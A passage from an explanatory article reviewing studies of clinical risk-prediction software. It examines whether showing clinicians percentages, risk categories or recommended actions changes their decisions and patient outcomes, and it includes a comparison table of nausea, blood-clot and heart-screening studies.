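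The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a preset threshold, because the tasks differed in other ways. An ultrasound scan is nearly harmless and the right next step for almost anyone with a positive result, whereas no single treatment suits everybody with back pain. The screening studies also tended to measure whether a clinician ordered a test or a patient attended an appointment, which is easier to change than pain. A preset threshold didn't always help, either. One system hid vaccination reminders that it predicted clinicians would ignore, which didn't change how many vaccines they ordered.

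The evidence is also weak. Naye and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be high in all four randomised studies and serious or critical in the other seven. They added the comparison between simple and complex tasks as an exploratory analysis after registering their plan. None of the 11 studies reported how often clinicians agreed with the AI or overrode it, so we can't tell how common over-reliance was in any of them.

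### The category or the action

When a clinical screen shows a category, it usually also suggests an action. The four studies with the most clearly described messages illustrate the difficulty this creates.

| Study | What clinicians received | What they did | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nausea trial | Percentage | Gave more to high-risk patients | No clear change in nausea |
| Second nausea study | Percentage and advice on drugs | Gave more to high-risk patients | Less nausea |
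| CLOT | "Elevated risk" and advice from a specialist | Followed the advice for 26% of children | No fall in clots |
| Heart screening trial | Positive result, advice to consider a scan, reminders | Ordered more scans for high-risk patients | More diagnoses |

None of these systems gave clinicians a category without advice. If the heart screening software worked better than it would have with a percentage, the reason might be the word "positive", the suggested scan or the weekly email.

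There are good reasons to suspect the recommended action. An anaesthetist who sees "62%" or "high risk" still has to decide how many drugs to give, whereas "Give two drugs" makes that decision for them. An instruction may also carry more authority than a description, as it did in the crisis line experiment.

Naye and colleagues cite studies in which clinicians overrode more than half of medication alerts and accepted fewer as the alerts became more frequent. A low cut-off for issuing an instruction can therefore make clinicians less attentive to it, because the instruction appears more often.

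A hospital can recommend an action and still show the percentage. The second Utrecht display did both, and it was the one associated with less nausea. Somebody still has to choose the cut-offs for the advice, but a doctor who can see the percentage can tell whether her patient is close to a cut-off.
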